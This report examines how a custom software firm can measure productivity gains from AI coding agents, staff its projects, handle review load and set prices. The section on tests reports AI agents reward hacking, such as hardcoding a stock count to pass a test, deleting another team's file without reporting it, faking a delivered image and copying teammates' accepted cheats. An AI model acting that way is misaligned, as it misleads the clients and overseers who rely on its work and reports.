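In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Readers can infer very little about output per person from the share of code AI writes, so the forecast did not imply that firms would need only a tenth of their programmers.

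Amodei's forecast is hard to check, because no public count covers the private code of all software employers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognize AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions by US developers on GitHub. Their data came from around the time of the forecast or earlier. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Code made about 4% of all GitHub commits, a figure that excludes other AI tools. The forecast was probably too early for the industry as a whole, but some programmers did reach 90%. One Microsoft engineer described to Murphy-Hill and colleagues making changes in which an agent wrote nearly all the code, and Boris Cherny of Anthropic had stopped using his code editor by the end of 2025.

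Suppose, though, that he had been right about everyone. A developer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 10 and have AI write the other 90. AI's share would be 90%, but the program would be the same length as before, and she would have saved only the time she used to spend typing. If coding took 15% of her week, as in the Microsoft breakdown, her output could rise by at most 18%.

Or she might keep writing her 100 lines while AI adds more. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. If they wrote as much by hand as before, AI's share would have been 94%, but releases rose only 30%. Some of the extra code was useful work that had not been released, and some was probably padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. Either way, a firm could not work out from the 90% figure how many people it needs.

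### How a firm of 200 could measure its own gain

In this example, the invented firm has 200 people, including 150 engineers in 15 teams of ten. By the end of 2026 such a firm very likely uses some AI, and METR's experience suggests that many engineers would refuse to give it up for an experiment. The firm can instead measure the effect of moving to a newer tool, for instance from assistants that suggest code to agents that work alone for hours. Teams waiting for the new tool keep using the old one.

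Before work starts, the firm should decide what counts as finished, which for client work means accepted by the client. Because tasks differ in size, someone outside the team should estimate each one in advance, in hours at the old pace, and not revise the estimate later. The firm then records the hours people actually spent, including time instructing and checking the AI, along with the days from request to delivery and the cost of the software. *AI-driven Software Development* recommends measuring delivery time, defects, maintainability, security and developers' satisfaction, and rejects the amount of generated code as a measure.

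The next step is to set a baseline, which needs at least about six months of records to be useful. A year is better because client work has busy and quiet seasons. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used 15 months. If the firm has good records from before it used any AI, it can also compare current work with those, but its clients, staff and prices will have changed since then.

The firm then introduces the tool in three waves of five teams, four months apart, with the order drawn by lot. Without a lottery, the keenest teams or those with the most suitable projects will go first. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, ran into this problem on GitHub. In the month when developers first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The tool may have made new languages feasible, or developers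 may have adopted it because they had just started an unfamiliar project, and the researchers do not claim to know which. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because colleagues share code and review one another's changes.

Comparing results with those of teams still waiting for AI also helps avoid crediting or blaming AI for changes that were happening anyway. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents. Without the second group, the change would have looked like an effect of the agents.

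For at least 90 days after each piece of work is accepted, the firm should record the defects the client reports and the hours people spend on repairs, and count those hours toward the original job. Pandita, Devanbu and Izadi (2026) compiled about 110,000 open-source pull requests and found that developers rework agents' code more over time than code written by people. Since Xogito and its competitors often maintain a program for years, it is also worth asking a developer to extend something the team built with AI a few months earlier. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) used a similar test, in which people built a website, then answered questions about their code and added to it. Using agents made them more productive but reduced their understanding of the code.

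The comparison should leave out roughly the first ten weeks. In Demirer and colleagues' data, commits shot up by 259% in the first week with an agent, as people tried it out, and only later settled at around 109%. It should also go on for longer than one quarter, since the gain at the company with the "2x" mandate was still growing after nine months. The calculation is then

*gain = (new output / old output, teams with the tool) / (new output / old output, waiting teams) − 1*

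With invented figures, it might look like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted work, teams with the tool | 100 | 135 | +35% |
| Accepted work, waiting teams | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Accepted and needing no major repair within 90 days, teams with the tool | 95 | 122 | +28% |
| Accepted and needing no major repair within 90 days, waiting teams | 95 | 104 | +9% |

The waiting teams also improved by 10%, so the tool itself raised accepted work by 23%. If everyone at the firm gained as much as the teams with the tool, 163 people could do the work of 200. Counting only work that held up for 90 days, the tool's effect is 17%, and the firm would need about 170 people. Using the first row alone would give 148, because that row includes the improvement the waiting teams made without the tool.

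A firm of this size will not get a precise answer. With 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR had an interval 24 percentage points wide for its new participants and 47 for the returning ones. With fifteen teams, the firm can probably tell a doubling from no gain at all, which is the main thing to know before halving the staff, but probably not 15% from 30%. The result will also go out of date. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the effect of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, so a firm should repeat the measurement when it changes tools.

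### Signs of a misleading result

The clearest warning sign is a gain that shrinks as the measure gets closer to the client. If commits have doubled but accepted work is up 10%, work is backing up somewhere and the firm's capacity has not doubled. A rise in pull requests is especially suspect when bonuses or job security depend on it, and it helps to check whether the average pull request has become smaller.

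Changes in which people or tasks are counted can also distort the figures. If the firm sheds junior staff during the trial, output per person will rise even if nobody works faster, so it helps to follow the same people throughout. The tool will also look more effective than it is if the teams using it take the new projects and leave old, tangled systems to the others, or if people quietly drop difficult tasks. The firm should count every task that a team accepted, including those it abandoned.

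Longer working hours can also make AI's speedup look larger than it is. Engineers who start agents in the evening and check them before breakfast may finish more each week without finishing more per hour, and a plan to halve the staff would then depend on the remaining staff continuing to work those extra hours. If the only evidence is a survey in which developers say they are three times as fast, the firm still lacks the measurements to work out how many people it needs.

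## Which work still needs people

A firm that knows its overall gain from AI still has to work out which people it can do without. One way is to let AI agents attempt whole paid projects alone and see where they fail.

The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture and video animation. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in all, or about $600 each.

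Each project starts with a client's brief and input files, and the agent must deliver finished files without help. The professionals whose work sets the standard needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen from 2.5% to about 16% by July 2026, when the Center tested Claude Fable 5. The rise came partly from better models and partly from a second agent that the Center added for the July tests. This agent checked the work against the brief and sent it back until it found no more faults or the budget ran out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

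### What a failed project costs

Even Fable 5.2 fell short on 58.7% of the projects. A client who receives one of these can't use it, so she has to explain what is wrong and wait again, perhaps past the date when her business needed it. Under a fixed-price contract she may withhold payment until the work is right, and under a time-and-materials contract she may get a bill for the extra hours.

A contractor would want to catch the failures before the client does, but failed work can look finished. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of its model, and the only way to tell was to open the model and inspect its shape. The Center also tried using AI graders in place of people. 新智元 reports that the AI graders overstated one new model's success rate by a factor of about 2.5 and another's by a factor of almost 3.

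Suppose a firm has 100 projects that would each take a person 30 hours, and agents complete 41 of them acceptably. Someone spends 3 hours on each project briefing the agent and checking the result. If people then have to redo the other 59 from scratch, the firm spends 2,070 hours instead of 3,000, and 138 people could do the work of 200. If they can repair each failure in 10 hours, the total is 890 hours, and about 60 people would be enough. The firm could halve its staff if failures took no more than about 20 hours each to repair, on average.

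So the 41.3% success rate could be high enough for Spathis's forecast or much too low, depending on how much of the failed work people can reuse, which the index doesn't measure. Software is only one of the index's 23 fields, and its success rate may be different. Every project starts with a finished brief and ends at delivery, so the index leaves out the work contractors do before and after.

Epoch AI has tried the newest models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including those two, met the organization's standard for an employee.

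### One project from first meeting to repair

Suppose a client, a wholesaler of restaurant equipment, wants its customers to reorder parts online, and its stock records are in a 20-year-old program. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) describes a division of labor in which agents draft or carry out most of each stage, while people set the goal, choose between options and approve the result.

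The first job is to find out what the wholesaler wants. An agent can turn notes from the first meeting into a specification, list the gaps and build a rough version for the client to try. People still have to talk to the sales manager and the warehouse staff, who may want different things, and get them to agree on what to leave out. People also have to discover what nobody thought to mention, such as the regular customers' discounts, which the salespeople remember but have never entered in the stock program. If the specification omits the discounts, the mistake shows up much later, when a customer receives the wrong invoice even though the program follows the specification exactly.

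Agents can propose several structures for a program and criticize each one. A person chooses among them, because the choice depends on what the wholesaler can afford to run and who will maintain the program later. A poor choice may do no visible harm for a year, until a small change takes weeks of work.

Agents can now do most of the coding. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an agent's change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. At a lower effort setting, Fable's attempts cost $6.72 each on average, about as much as eight minutes of a developer's time at $50 an hour. A firm can therefore afford several attempts at a task, but someone has to choose between them. People also divide up the work, give agents access to the client's systems and step in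 when an agent goes wrong.

During code review, an agent can point out likely mistakes and explain an unfamiliar change. A developer still decides whether the change belongs in the program and is responsible if it goes wrong. If review fails and she approves code she doesn't understand, the trouble appears later, when she has to repair it.

Agents also write and run tests. But if the same agent writes the wholesaler's program and its tests from the same specification, both will leave out the discounts and every test will pass. People need to try the program with real orders, preferably alongside the salespeople who know what the prices should be.

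Agents can prepare the new version for release and run the final checks. People choose a quiet night to release it, train the warehouse staff and decide whether to go back to the old system if something breaks. A failed release is usually obvious because orders stop arriving.

Repair comes next and may go on for years. Agents can watch for errors, sort reports and propose fixes, but people decide what is urgent and whether a complaint concerns a fault or a new request. That distinction may determine who pays. The signs of a bad repair are that the same fault comes back or the next fix takes longer.

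Agents have taken over coding more fully than any of the other steps. Designers, project managers and the people who talk to clients are harder to do without, though few of them write code.

### Why passing tests is not enough

An agent can pass a test without doing the job. Suppose a test checks that the wholesaler's website shows 12 fryers in stock. The agent could pass by connecting the website to the stock program, or by writing code that always shows 12. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

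The security company Gray Swan runs each AI model through 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

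Some of the scenarios involve harm that no test of the finished work would reveal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

If a team accepts 1,200 changes a month and agents cheat on client work as often as in these scenarios, about 10 of the changes would involve cheating with the model that cheats 0.8% of the time, 49 with the model at 4.1% and 754 with the model at 62.8%. The true rates could be quite different, since Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to look for this behavior. But the gap between models is wide enough that the choice of model affects how many people a firm needs to check the work.

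The instructions AI agents receive also affect whether they cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, using six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Agents also copied one another. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A firm with many agents on one project should therefore delete rejected cheats from the shared record and hide some of its tests from the agents.

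### When review fills the day

People need time to check work, and a firm that halves its staff has fewer hours for it. In an invented example, ten developers each work seven hours and make four changes a day. A colleague needs 30 minutes to review each change, so review takes 20 of the team's 70 daily hours.

The firm then lets five developers go and expects the other five to triple their output with AI. The firm's total output would rise from 40 changes a day to 60, but reviewing them would take 30 of the 35 hours the five developers work between them each day. Each developer would have an hour a day left for everything else, including client calls, specifications and instructing the agents.

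| Team | Changes a day | Hours of review | Hours left | Other work possible per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers | 40 | 20 | 50 | 75 minutes |
| Five developers, tripled output | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 minutes |
| The same five, AI reviews first and people take 10 minutes | 60 | 10 | 25 | 25 minutes |
| The same five, people review only half the changes | 60 | 15 | 20 | 20 minutes |

Five minutes of other work per change is unlikely to be enough. If each change needs 20 minutes of other work, it takes 50 minutes in all, and five developers can finish 42 a day. That is enough to replace the original ten, but with almost no extra output. If each change needs 30 minutes, the five could finish only 35.

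Automated review could change this. If an AI reviewer finds the routine mistakes first and cuts the time a person spends reviewing to 10 minutes, a change with 20 minutes of other work takes half an hour. The five developers could then finish 70 changes a day, 75% more than the original team.

The firm could also let AI alone review the 30 least risky changes each day, which would save 15 hours a day. Suppose this lets through one extra fault every two days. Repairing each fault would have to take more than 30 hours to cancel the time saved. On hours alone, skipping human review looks attractive for a change to the color of a button. It looks much worse for a change to how the wholesaler charges its customers, because one fault could affect every invoice and the firm could lose the client.

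The Remote Labor Index offers some support for having AI review work before a person does, but less for having it make the final decision. The Center believes its checking agent helped turn extra spending into better work. However, AI graders were poor judges of whether finished projects were acceptable.

In real projects, review has not shrunk as output has grown. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) followed two open-source projects that make software for running AI models. In one, merged changes rose from an average of 38 a month in 2023 to 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026, and general discussion comments rose from 0.87 per change to 3.63, although the typical change did not get bigger. The researchers estimate that comments written by bots account for only 15% to 20% of the increase in comments.

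Li and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the growth in discussion, since the two projects they studied also attracted many more contributors. A firm that halves its staff would have to handle the extra discussion with fewer people.

### One engineer in place of four

A case from the Brazilian bank Itaú shows how far staffing can be cut in good conditions. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how an engineer built a digital signature service with AI agents in August and September 2025. The bank had planned the job for four people over about 18 weeks, and he finished it in nine. Staff cost fell from 492,000 reais to 60,000, and AI cost another 5,000 to 7,000.

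One agent gathered requirements and another turned them into specifications. The engineer worked with a coding agent on the business rules and reviewed everything it wrote. He let another agent handle routine work, such as connecting services, on its own. All 113 integration tests, which check that parts of a system work together, passed before release. The bank found one fault in final checks and none after release.

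By the plan's figures, he did the work with an eighth of the labor. The saving is somewhat smaller when measured against the team's past record of four to five features in four three-week work periods. At that pace, four people would have needed four to five periods for the same five features. He needed three, so he used between a fifth and a seventh of the labor.

The paper also compares hours per unit of complexity, but that comparison is unusable. It reports a fall from 8.93 hours to 2.2 as 51%, when it is 75%. At 2.2 hours per unit, the 890 units he delivered would have taken 218 hours a week, more than the 168 in a week.

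The engineer also had more help than the title suggests. A specialist checked accessibility, and other people did the final checks. Even as he produced more, each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days from start to delivery, which the researchers attributed to waiting for approvals and handoffs.

He had eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's systems, and could tell when an agent was wrong. Vague specifications produced unusable code whichever tool he used. They most often left out undocumented behavior in older systems, much like the wholesaler's discounts. A custom software firm starting with a new client would know less about that client's systems.

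The results come from a single project with no comparison team working at the same time, and the engineer was also one of the researchers. If he had fallen ill, nobody else would have known the whole system. Vilas Boas and colleagues think two engineers and a part-time product specialist would be a more durable team, but they have not tested this. Today's agents are much better than the ones he used, so the researchers regard the result as a lower bound on what the same arrangement could now produce.

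The case makes large cuts on some projects believable. It is weaker evidence for cuts across a whole firm, because the bank could choose a suitable project and the right person for it, while a firm of 200 has to staff every project it has sold.

### Defects, security and upkeep

The single fault at Itaú is encouraging, but the service had only just gone into use in October 2025, and the paper doesn't cover long-term upkeep. Upkeep may be the largest expense of AI-written code. Bhati argues that agents tend to write too much code because writing it takes little effort, and to make small local fixes because redesigning a program uses more tokens. In the wholesaler's program, an agent might add one customer's discount to the checkout page and another's to the invoices. Both fixes work, but the next developer has to find and change the rule in two places.

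Programmers call the extra work that such shortcuts create later technical debt. Bhati presents the idea that agents increase this debt as a hypothesis and calls for long-term studies. Pandita and colleagues' finding that developers rework agents' code more often fits the hypothesis. However, Li and colleagues cite an evaluation in which many of the agents' changes removed signs of poor design, though some made the code more complex.

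Security flaws are harder to notice than ordinary faults, because a program can work well for customers and still let a stranger read their orders. Tests of the intended features won't reveal such a flaw, so someone also has to test what an attacker might try. Another study that Li and colleagues cite found that developers merged agents' security-related changes less often and took longer to review them. That suggests people are being careful, but it doesn't show how many flaws they miss. At Itaú, code had to pass automatic security scans, but the researchers did not study the security of AI-written code.

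Agents can also do damage while they work. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes a website, Reward Hacking in the Wild, that has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. These include 622 classed as destructive actions and 45 as tampering with tests. About 79% of all the reports involved little or no lasting harm, and 3.4% involved severe harm. The reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody has verified them, an AI model sorted them, and the number of uses without trouble is unknown. They are still a good reason to keep backups and to stop agents from deleting a client's data without permission.

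### Whether to cut junior or senior staff

Agents can now do many of the small, well-defined tasks that firms used to give beginners, so junior developers may seem the obvious people to cut. The Itaú case supports this. The engineer's experience made the agents useful, and Vilas Boas and colleagues argue that on familiar, well-specified work the agents already provide the breadth a junior colleague would have added. Bhati, citing Anthropic's data, says experienced Claude users succeed considerably more often than newcomers.

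Experience probably matters more when developers use agents, because they spend more of their time specifying work and judging the results. A senior developer may also be the only person who remembers why a client's system works the way it does. The case for cutting senior rather than junior staff is that they cost more, and that the least experienced developers gained most from AI in Cui and colleagues' trials. If a junior developer with an agent can do most of what a senior one does, the firm saves more money per person by keeping the junior. But those trials tested a tool that suggested code as people typed, so the result may not hold for agents.

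For the first year or two, cutting juniors is probably safer for the firm's clients. Later, the firm will run short of people who can review work, as the ones it has leave. Suppose a firm has 20 reviewers and 15% of them leave each year. If it trains no replacements, it will have about 10 after four years. To stay at 20, it needs three new reviewers a year, and if each takes five years to train, it has to hire them long before it notices a shortage. It could hire experienced people from competitors, but that gets expensive if the competitors have stopped training juniors too.

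The firm might not need 20 reviewers in five years. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, and if AI review improves as quickly, the money spent training reviewers could be wasted. But if the firm trains too few, it may be unable to repair programs its clients depend on, which would be worse than paying some extra salaries.

Keeping juniors on the payroll doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, people who used agents understood their own code less well. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 48 studies, concludes that training should concentrate on judgment, checking and directing AI. At a custom software firm, a junior could review changes with a senior developer, explain what each change does and fix some faults without an agent. The senior has to fit this training into the same working day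 as the reviews.

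## What clients will pay when the work takes fewer hours

A firm that charges by the hour sends smaller bills when it works faster. Suppose 200 people each bill 1,600 hours a year at $50 an hour, which brings in $16 million. If AI doubles their output, 100 people can do the same work, but at the same rate they bring in only $8 million.

The firm's costs fall by less than its revenue. Suppose each person costs $56,000 a year, and rent, sales and other overheads stay at $2 million. Going from 200 people to 100 then cuts the firm's annual profit from $2.8 million to $400,000, before paying for the AI.

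### What AI costs per developer

In April 2026, the company with the "2x" mandate was paying for Claude Code at a rate of about $10,300 per developer a year, or 13% of the $80,000 that each person in the example bills. For a firm of 100, that cost would turn the $400,000 profit into a loss of about $600,000.

That company's bill may not be unusual. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per FrontierCode attempt. At that price, a developer who ordered ten attempts a day would spend about $1,400 in a month of 21 working days. At Itaú, the AI cost roughly a tenth as much as the engineer.

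AI bills can rise even as the cost of a given result falls. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the tasks in Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. Yet the AI bill at the "2x" company rose about twentyfold in nine months, as its developers did more with agents. A firm planning its staffing for 2027 would be unwise to assume its AI bill will shrink.

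### Raising the hourly rate

To bring in $16 million with 100 people, the firm would have to charge $100 an hour. A client whose job takes half the hours would pay the same total as before. She would get her program sooner, but a competitor that also uses AI could easily offer her a lower price.

But the firm doesn't need to keep all its revenue. With 100 people and the AI bill included, it breaks even at about $54 an hour and earns its old profit of $2.8 million at about $71. At $71, a job that used to take 1,000 hours and cost $50,000 takes 500 hours and costs $35,500, so the client saves 29%. At any rate between $71 and $100, both the firm and the client do better than they did before AI.

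A higher rate is the simplest change, because the rest of the contract can stay the same. But the client sees the higher rate before she sees whether the work goes faster, and she bears the risk that it won't. The table shows what happens if the job takes 800 hours instead of the 500 the firm expected.

| Contract | Client pays, 500 hours | Client pays, 800 hours | Firm's profit, 500 hours | Firm's profit, 800 hours |
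|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 an hour | $25,000 | $40,000 | −$2,000 | −$3,100 |
| $71 an hour | $35,500 | $56,800 | $8,500 | $13,700 |
| Fixed price of $35,500 | $35,500 | $35,500 | $8,500 | −$7,600 |

At $71 an hour, the firm earns more when a job takes longer. Few firms would work slowly on purpose, since they want the client to return, but an hourly contract gives them little reason to invest in working faster.

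### Fixed prices and payment by result

A fixed price reverses that incentive. The firm keeps whatever time it saves, and the client knows her bill in advance. But the firm pays for vague specifications, failed agent runs and repairs. It also has to argue about what the price includes, because every extra request now costs it money.

Firms that build software to order were still doing fairly little fixed-price work in late 2025. Nolan, Dezort and Dyke (2026), in *We're on IT*, a William Blair report for investors, put fixed-price contracts at 7% of revenue for Grid Dynamics and 19% for EPAM, a large software engineering company, compared with 60% for the consultancy Accenture. Size probably makes fixed-price work safer, because a firm with thousands of projects can absorb a few bad estimates, while a firm of 200 people might have one contract large enough to wipe out a year's profit.

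Payment by result goes further, since the client pays only for something that works. Globant, an Argentine company that also builds software to order, has moved in this direction. Nolan and colleagues describe its AI Pods, introduced in June 2025, as a subscription that replaces billing for effort. Caldero (2026) reports in *Globant Launches Glob.AI With Pay-Per-Output AI Services* that the company's newer Glob.AI sells expert-supervised AI services "by validated output or consumption".

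If the client pays for validated output, Globant bears the cost of failed attempts, whereas a client who pays for consumption pays for the AI's work whether or not it succeeds, much as she would pay for a slow developer's hours. A client should also ask who validates the output.

A firm could even tie its fee to the client's business, for example by taking a share of the restaurant wholesaler's online orders. That might pay well, but the firm would lose money if the wholesaler's salespeople never told customers about the website.

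### Finding more clients

The firm could also keep all 200 people and sell more work, as Raman Puri hoped to do at SVAM. Nobody loses a job, and the firm keeps its reviewers. But if each person can now produce twice as much, clients have to order twice as much software to keep everyone busy, and the firm pays idle staff until they do.

Even then, at $50 an hour, 200 busy people bring in the same $16 million as before. The AI bill of about $2.1 million cuts the profit from $2.8 million to about $750,000. A surcharge of $6.40 an hour would make up the difference.

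In that case clients spend about the same in total and get twice as much software. Whether they would want that much depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. An elasticity of 0 means clients order the same amount whatever it costs. At 1, they spend the same total at any price. Above 1, they spend more in total when the price falls.

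### How elasticity changes the number of staff

Suppose output per person rises by a gain *g*, which is 1 for a doubling, and competition forces the firm to pass all of it on to clients. The price of a finished job falls to 1/(1 + *g*) of its old level, so clients buy (1 + *g*)^elasticity times as much. Each person also produces (1 + *g*) times as much. Dividing the first of these by the second gives

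*staff needed = present staff × (1 + g)^(elasticity − 1)*

For a firm of 200:

| Elasticity | Staff needed if output per person rises 50% | Staff needed if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 163 | 141 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 245 | 283 |

The first row shows the staffing arithmetic for a fixed amount of work. The other rows show that AI with the same effect on output could halve the firm or make it grow by 40%.

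Spathis expected to get more work done with half the staff. If "more" means 20% more and he passed the whole gain on to clients, his forecast implies that a 58% price cut would lead them to order only 20% more work, an elasticity of about 0.2. That is possible, but it is a pessimistic view of demand, and Spathis also said he might find more business.

The formula assumes that labor is the only cost, that every kind of work speeds up equally, that elasticity stays the same over a very large change in price, and that clients respond at once. If each person also needs $10,300 of AI a year, labor is no longer the only cost, and the firm can't cut its price by half. With an elasticity of 1, it then needs 177 people instead of 200, because about $1.8 million of what clients spend goes to the AI supplier.

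The firm might also keep part of the gain. If output per person doubles but the firm cuts the price of a project by only 29%, as in the $71 example, an elasticity of 1 means clients still spend $16 million in total. The work then takes only 141 people, so staff can lose their jobs even though client spending hasn't fallen.

Company accounts don't show the elasticity of demand for custom software, because they list revenue, which is price times quantity, but not how much software the company delivered. A firm can get a rough figure from its own sales, for instance by picking half of its small fixed-price proposals at random and quoting 20% less on those. If the cheaper half brings in 10% more work than the other half, the elasticity is about 0.4.

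That test would probably overstate how much work the trade as a whole would gain. A firm that cuts its price alone takes clients from its rivals. If every firm cuts its price at once, no firm gains clients from its rivals, and the extra work has to come from projects that clients would not otherwise have ordered.

### Whether cheaper software brings more work

Many such projects probably exist. The wholesaler might have an idea for a program that is worth $30,000 to her but would cost $50,000 to build, so she never mentions it to a developer. If the price falls to $25,000, she orders it, and the program then needs upkeep for years. When the elasticity is above 1, economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal.

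EPAM's chief executive, Balazs Fejes, made a similar argument on the company's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026. "Coding gets automated, engineering doesn't," he said (EPAM, 2026). He thinks the biggest opportunity is replacing old software, which clients have put off for years and can now afford to do. For one wealth management firm, EPAM was working out what more than 10 million lines of old code did, in 60% less time than before. Fejes had reason to be optimistic because he was telling shareholders about his own company's prospects, but replacing old systems is a plausible source of work, and Xogito also offers this service.

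Data on finished applications are less encouraging. Demirer and colleagues, cited by Malo and colleagues, found more new applications across software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. However, those applications were ready-made, while a client who orders a program for her own warehouse already has a use for it.

### Clients who build their own software

The main reply to the Jevons argument is that clients may well want more software but write it themselves with AI. Malo and colleagues set out what a customer would have to compare:

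*cost of buying = price + integration + administration + cost of being tied to the supplier*

*cost of building = writing + checking + migration + hosting and maintenance + expected cost of failure*

Building software makes sense if it costs less than buying it, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. AI clearly lowers the cost of writing software. Malo and colleagues leave open whether AI also lowers the costs of checking, maintenance and failure.

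Suppose the wholesaler compares costs over three years. A custom software firm would charge $50,000 plus $15,000 a year for upkeep, and her own staff's time would cost $5,000, for a total of $100,000. Her staff could instead write the program with agents for $10,000, check it for $12,000 and move the data for $5,000. Hosting and maintenance would cost $12,000 a year. A 20% chance of a failure that loses her $150,000 in orders would add an expected $30,000, bringing the total for building to $93,000.

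Building is slightly cheaper, but if she would pay $10,000 to have someone else responsible for the program, she should still buy. If the firm halves its prices, buying costs only $52,500. The firm can keep her as a client, but it may have to give up much of its gain from AI to do so. Malo and colleagues likewise argue that a customer who could credibly build her own software may push a vendor's price down before the vendor loses a sale.

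Malo and colleagues write mostly about ready-made products, such as screen recorders and PDF editors. A custom software firm could gain or lose work. A company that decides to replace a product with its own tool might hire Xogito to build it, or to repair it when it breaks. It might also stop hiring firms like Xogito for small internal tools.

The tools are already good enough for clients to try. On Vibe Code Bench, where AI models build web applications from short descriptions, nine recent models scored between 86% and 92%. The score is the average share of tests each application passed, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten applications worked completely. The models also had a prepared environment.

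A much more ambitious project, the open-source Craft suite, shows that a large codebase can still be far from a usable product. Its developers set out to imitate 12 programs, including Photoshop and Excel, and produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work. In their roadmaps, they rate the typical application as 50% ready for real use.

Some clients have already changed what they buy. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses, in which 32% said their employer had decided against buying a software product or feature because its own staff could build it with coding agents. A single skipped purchase counts, so we can infer little from this figure about the money involved. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 people described the software they built in-house. Small scripts were the most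 common answer, at 77%, and only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors.

US national accounts show no general shift toward companies building their own software. Software that firms made for themselves fell from 14.0% of private software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025. Custom software, the category that includes firms like Xogito, fell from 39.7% to 37.1%, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. So at least up to 2025, firms like Xogito were losing share to packaged software rather than to their clients' own developers. A category's share can fall while spending on it rises, if total spending grows enough. The accounts also value in-house software by what developers earn, so the figure would not rise if a team built twice as much for the same pay.

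Small jobs look more exposed than large ones. The number of active buyers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr fell 21.9% in a year, but spending per buyer rose. Active clients on Upwork, a similar marketplace, fell 4.1%. Both sites sell many services besides software, and Fiverr's management mentioned falling traffic as well as AI.

### Revenue and headcount at listed firms

By late 2026, the largest custom software firms were neither shrinking nor hiring on a large scale. They should have been shrinking if clients were rapidly abandoning such firms, and hiring if the Jevons argument was right and AI had already raised output a lot.

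EPAM is the best test because it publishes both revenue and headcount. At its investor day, it reported revenue of almost $5.46 billion for 2025 and a staff of 62,000 (EPAM, 2026). That is about $88,000 per person, close to the $80,000 at the invented firm. Headcount was about 62,350 in September 2025 (EPAM, 2025) and about 62,750 in March 2026 (EPAM, 2026). The number of people who deliver client work fell by 0.2% over the first three months of 2026.

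EPAM's revenue grew 4.5% year on year in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.3% in the third, when it was $1.426 billion (EPAM, 2026). Excluding acquisitions and currency movements, growth slowed from 3.4% to 2.5%. Nolan and colleagues had summarized EPAM's outlook in January as demand outstripping efficiency gains, leading to continued hiring. Headcount grew only 0.6% in the six months to March, so there was little sign of that hiring yet.

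EPAM's figures fit two explanations. AI may have raised output per person only slightly, in which case elasticity can't be inferred from stable staffing. Or AI may have raised output per person a lot while clients bought about that much more work, which would mean an elasticity near 1. Under the formula, revenue and staff change by the same percentage, so revenue per person would stay flat in either case. EPAM's has stayed flat, at about $89,000 a year in the third quarter of 2025 and $90,000 in the second quarter of 2026, using the March headcount.

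Nolan and colleagues report a different result at Cognizant, a larger IT services company. Its revenue per employee rose 8% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, when contracts based on outcomes made up 47% of its sales. Such contracts may have let Cognizant keep some of the gain from AI, but the rise could also reflect a change in the kind of work it does.

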